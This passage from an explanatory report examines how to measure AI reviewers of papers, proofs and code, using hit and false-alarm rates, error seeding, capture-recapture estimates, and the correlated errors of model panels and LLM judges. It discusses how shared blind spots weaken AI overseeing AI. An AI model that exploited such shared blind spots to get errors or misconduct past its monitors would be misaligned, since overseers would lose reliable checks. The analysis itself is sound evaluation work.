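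User feedback is therefore a risky guide for improving a reviewer. Suppose a system makes 20 comments on a paper, and eight are false alarms. A developer who removes the ten least certain comments might get rid of seven false alarms and three real findings. Users would see the share of correct comments rise from 60% to 90%, and nobody would complain about the three errors the review no longer mentions.

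Another reviewer can sometimes find errors that earlier reviews missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript in which GPT-6 Pro had drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory. After OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, a separate proof-checking system, OSVerify, found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof, which the author would otherwise have had no reason to suspect.

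In each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI, OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after correction. These are selected successes, and there is no count of the mistakes OSVerify missed or the false alarms it raised.

AAAI could look for missed errors on a much larger scale, because it kept the output of every stage for its 22,977 papers. As authors publish corrections over the next few years, the organisers could check whether the AI review had mentioned each error, whether an earlier stage had found it, and whether the human reviewers had noticed it.

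## What a catch rate means: false alarms, sample size and shared blind spots

Ranking AI reviewers only by the share of known faults they catch can put the worse reviewer first, because that share doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each pass or fail the same papers, some flawed and some sound. Reviewer X fails 90% of the flawed papers and 60% of the sound ones, while Reviewer Y fails 70% of the flawed papers and 10% of the sound ones.

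### Skill and strictness

Signal detection theory, a method from radar engineering and psychology, separates a reviewer's skill from its strictness. Let $H$ be the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags and $F$ the share of sound items that it flags. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well the reviewer tells flawed items from sound ones, and the criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant it is to flag anything:

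$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

For Reviewer X, $d' = 1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$. For Reviewer Y, $d' = 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80$. A reviewer that flags at random has a $d'$ of 0, however many faults it catches. A positive $c$ means the reviewer is lenient, and a negative $c$ means it is strict.

These formulas assume that a reviewer forms an impression of how bad each item is and flags every item that seems worse than some cut-off. Impressions of sound items and of flawed items follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is $d'$, and $c$ is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between them. If Reviewer Y moved its cut-off until it caught 90% of the flawed papers, it would flag about 30% of the sound ones, half as many as Reviewer X.

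The same calculation works for some of the results in earlier sections.

| Reviewer and task | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review plus fabrication check | 82% | 45% | 1.03 | −0.39 |
| o3, fabrication check only | 98% | 84% | 1.06 | −1.52 |
| GPT-5.1, items missing from lists | 64% | 54% | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Judge that lists the expected facts first, medical notes | 25% | 3% | 1.24 | 1.31 |

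When Jiang and colleagues asked o3 only to check for fabrication, it flagged many more papers, but its $d'$ hardly changed. It seems to have distinguished fabricated papers from real ones about equally well under both instructions, and to have judged papers more strictly under the shorter one. The $d'$ estimate is rough because the 98% detection rate is 49 papers out of 50, and one fewer detection would have lowered $d'$ to 0.76.

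The judge of medical notes caught far fewer omissions than GPT-5.1 did, but it was much better at distinguishing complete items from incomplete ones. The two were tested on different tasks, so these results don't show that it is the better model.

$F$ has no obvious definition for a reviewer that writes comments. The false-alarm rates in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* are shares of reports, not of sound papers, so they can't be used in these formulas. Suppose a reviewer makes ten reports on each of 20 clean papers, and 5% of the 200 reports are false. If the ten false reports are on ten different papers, the reviewer has wrongly criticised half of the papers.

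### When flaws are rare

Most tests contain many flawed items, but an editor may see few. If a share $b$ of all items is flawed, the share of a reviewer's flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

Suppose 50 papers out of 1,000 have a serious flaw, so $b$ is 5%. Reviewer X flags 45 of the flawed papers and 570 sound ones, so about 7% of its flags are right. Reviewer Y flags 35 of the flawed papers and 95 sound ones, so about 27% of its flags are right. In a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound papers, 60% of X's flags and about 88% of Y's would be right.

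If 5% of papers are flawed and Reviewer Y catches 70% of them, it would have to flag fewer than 4% of sound papers for half of its flags to be right. The share of papers that are flawed, $b$, depends on what counts as a flaw. If any mistake counted, $b$ would be close to 100%, judging by the papers that Bianchi and colleagues searched.

### How many errors a test needs

The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 planted errors. If each detection is independent of the others, the 95% margin of error on a detection rate $p$ from $n$ errors is roughly

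$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{100}} \approx 0.09$$

The system's rate on similar errors could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors.

Comparing two reviewers on the same errors can be more precise than this suggests, because only the errors that exactly one of them catches affect the comparison. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with high reasoning effort and 66 without reasoning, but different splits could produce those totals. If the high setting caught five errors that the other missed and missed none that the other caught, chance alone would produce such a one-sided split about 6% of the time. If it caught 15 that the other missed and missed 10 that the other caught, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time.

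A test also needs enough sound papers to measure the false-alarm rate. A reviewer that flags none of 15 sound papers may appear to raise no false alarms, but a reviewer with a true false-alarm rate of 18% would also flag none of them about 5% of the time. If 5% of papers are flawed and the reviewer detects 70% of those, all of its flags are correct at a false-alarm rate of 0, but only 17% are correct at a rate of 18%.

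Errors in the same paper may also be less informative than errors in different papers. A paper with clear tables could make all ten of its planted errors easy to find. If a test plants $m$ errors in each paper and detections within a paper have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the detection rate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For Litvak's ten errors per paper, a correlation of 0.1 would give a factor of 1.9. The 100 errors would then count as only about 53 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 12 points instead of 9.

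The safest method is to resample whole papers. Zubeldia and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 papers at random from their 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated each detection rate. Their intervals were not consistently wider than those from the simple formula. For Claude Code with the long prompt, they found ±5.0 points in astrophysics and ±8.6 in machine learning, compared with ±7.2 and ±6.5 from the formula. In a separate check on the astrophysics papers, the spread of detections between papers averaged only 1.04 times what independent detections would produce. Clustering in those papers was therefore slight, although 15 papers are too few to rule out a moderate amount.

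### Estimating the errors that remain

An editor can use error seeding to estimate how many errors a review has left in a paper. The method involves planting errors in the text alongside the natural ones. Programmers used it in the 1970s, borrowing the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system that used artificial events to keep its radar operators alert.

Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 9 natural ones. If it finds natural errors at the same 75% rate, the text contains 9 / 0.75 = 12 of them, so it missed three. Applying the same reasoning to Bianchi and colleagues' figures gives the estimate of 6.5 mistakes per paper.

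The main assumption in using planted errors to estimate how many natural errors remain is that both kinds are equally hard to find. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and nine natural ones, the estimate is 12 natural errors in total, with three remaining. But if the reviewer finds only 30% of natural errors, there were 30 and 21 remain. The small sample adds uncertainty even if the assumption holds. With 15 of 20 found, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 53% and 89%, which implies 10 to 17 natural errors, before allowing for luck in finding the nine.

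Estimating each type of error separately helps if the planted errors have a different mix of types from the natural ones. Suppose the reviewer found all ten planted wrong numbers and five of the ten planted omissions. If the nine natural errors it found are three wrong numbers and six omissions, the better estimate of the natural total is 3 / 1.0 + 6 / 0.5 = 15 errors.

Planting many errors can change the detection rate. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older open-weight models on code with one to nine security flaws per file. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in files with one flaw and 39% in files with nine. Zubeldia and colleagues found no measurable effect from the severity of neighbouring errors, but every damaged copy in their test had four errors, so they couldn't compare these copies with ones that had only one error.

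Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. In the 1970s the mathematician George Pólya applied it to proofreaders. If one finds $a$ errors, another finds $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{ab}{c}$$

Suppose two reviewers find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the errors, there would be 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so both would have missed four.

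In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) proved that this estimate is usually close when a text has many errors and the proofreaders work independently. The estimate also requires that every reported error is real and that someone matches the two lists correctly. If the lists had 15 errors in common instead of 18, the estimate would be 48.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the text actually contains 60 errors, and neither reviewer can detect 20 of them. If the reviewers work independently on the other 40 and catch 75% and 60% of them, they would again find about 30 and 24 errors, with about 18 in common, and the estimate would again be 40. That estimate implies that about four errors remain unfound, when the true number is about 24.

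A milder form of the problem arises whenever some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose both reviewers find 80% of 30 easy errors and 20% of 30 hard ones. Each finds 30 errors, and they share about 20.4, so the estimate is 44 instead of 60. If the reviewers specialise, the estimate can be much too high, because a reviewer that checks only numbers and one that checks only citations would share few findings.

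The results from Zubeldia and colleagues can be used to test the method because the true number of errors is known. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 125 of the 177 planted errors and Claude Code with the long prompt caught 108. The correlation between their detections was 0.27, which implies that about 87 errors were caught by both. The formula gives an estimated total of 125 × 108 / 87 ≈ 155 errors. Together the two systems found about 146, so an editor using this method would expect about nine undetected errors, when there were about 31.

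More reviewers allow better estimates. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that let errors differ in difficulty, reviewers differ in skill, or both. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for useful results. But even with many reviewers, the method can't estimate how many errors there are that none of them would ever find.

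### Seven errors that eleven systems missed

Litvak's leaderboard has eleven entries. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that all eleven missed a given error would be the product of their miss rates:

$$0.29 \times 0.34 \times 0.40 \times 0.40 \times 0.41 \times 0.43 \times 0.44 \times 0.48 \times 0.58 \times 0.64 \times 0.70 \approx 0.00015$$

That is 0.015 errors in a test with 100. Seven errors escaped every system.

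This comparison exaggerates the problem, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each appear twice, at different reasoning settings. With one entry per model, the expected number rises to 0.1. With only the best entry from each of the five companies, it rises to 2.0, while the actual number is at least seven. The two commercial tools may also run on models from the other three companies.

The systems could miss the same errors without reasoning alike. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. If each system independently had a 90% chance of missing any deletion, all eleven would miss it 0.9¹¹ ≈ 31% of the time, so about seven of every 22 deletions would go uncaught. Whether or not the systems reason alike, an editor gains little by adding a twelfth of the same kind. A few of the seven may also be scoring mistakes, since a language model matched the comments to the errors and Litvak only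 spot-checked the matches.

### Models that err together

Multiple-choice questions test shared errors more cleanly, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

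Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. When they grouped models by accuracy, models from different developers made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups. Their measure of similarity has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

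Later studies measured what this does to panels of judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. The denominator is the same factor that applies to errors in the same paper.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked several panels to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from a reward-model benchmark.

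| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

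In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If the judges had the same error rates but erred independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, and a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel did no better than its best member, which scored 71.8% alone. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

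The effective number measures the independence of a panel's models, not their quality. The three leading models had the lowest effective number in the table and the highest accuracy, so replacing them with a more varied but weaker panel would have been a mistake. Their low effective number means that agreement between them adds little to the verdict of any one.

If a statistical test counts every vote as separate evidence, a difference can look significant when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs, with ten votes per pair. For one category of questions, the difference was significant in 79% of the samples when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it treated each pair as one observation.

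Some of these "shared errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to err together. This matters most for accurate judges. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would still show an error correlation of about 0.32. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation, but they report this for the weak open-weight judges, which already made many errors. Kohli's labels are majority votes by 100 people, and some are debatable.

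In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimous and apparently wrong on six of 198 science problems. Two were not genuine shared errors. The other four came from a shared convention or assumption, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole, rather than from scattered arithmetic slips.

A majority vote can also discard a correct minority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Pooling findings instead of voting keeps what the minority found, so a reviewer that is only partly independent can still be useful.

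Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the model's original output, which weakens the comparison.

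### Models that write, review and score

Many planted-error tests use one model to write the errors, another to review the papers and a third to decide what the review found. Mistakes these models share can distort the result.

A model can plant only the kinds of error it can recognise. Suppose 40% of the natural errors in a field are of kinds that no current model recognises. A reviewer might catch 75% of the errors in a test made entirely from the other 60%, but it would catch only 45% of all natural errors. Checking the planted errors with another model can widen this gap, because that model discards any error it doesn't recognise.

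The judge's mistakes matter most when it has no answer key. Kim and colleagues used each model's answers to grade other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. An old judge could therefore understate how much newer reviewers have improved.

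Using a judge from another company doesn't remove the bias. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against 41%.

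A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it catches another model's mistakes. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong about 8% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. So when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time (8% × 7.7). Incorrect labels may explain part of this, and the models were choosing between two answers, which is a different task from checking a criticism of a paper. Still, a judge that is right 92% of the time overall could approve most of the false alarms raised by a reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes.

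A judge's task is much easier when it has a description of the planted error. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, three models decided whether each review had found each known error, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When three models decided whether a general criticism of a clean paper was valid, with no answer key, their verdicts correlated at 0.32 to 0.58. Detection rates from such a panel are therefore more trustworthy than its false-alarm rates.

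The researchers also checked whether judges favoured reviewers from their own company. On average, a judge credited these reviewers with fewer detections than the other two judges did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. This is good evidence against favouritism by company, but the method can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a certain style of review.

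Detecting a shared preference requires a standard from outside the panel, such as human scoring, which the researchers had for only one paper.
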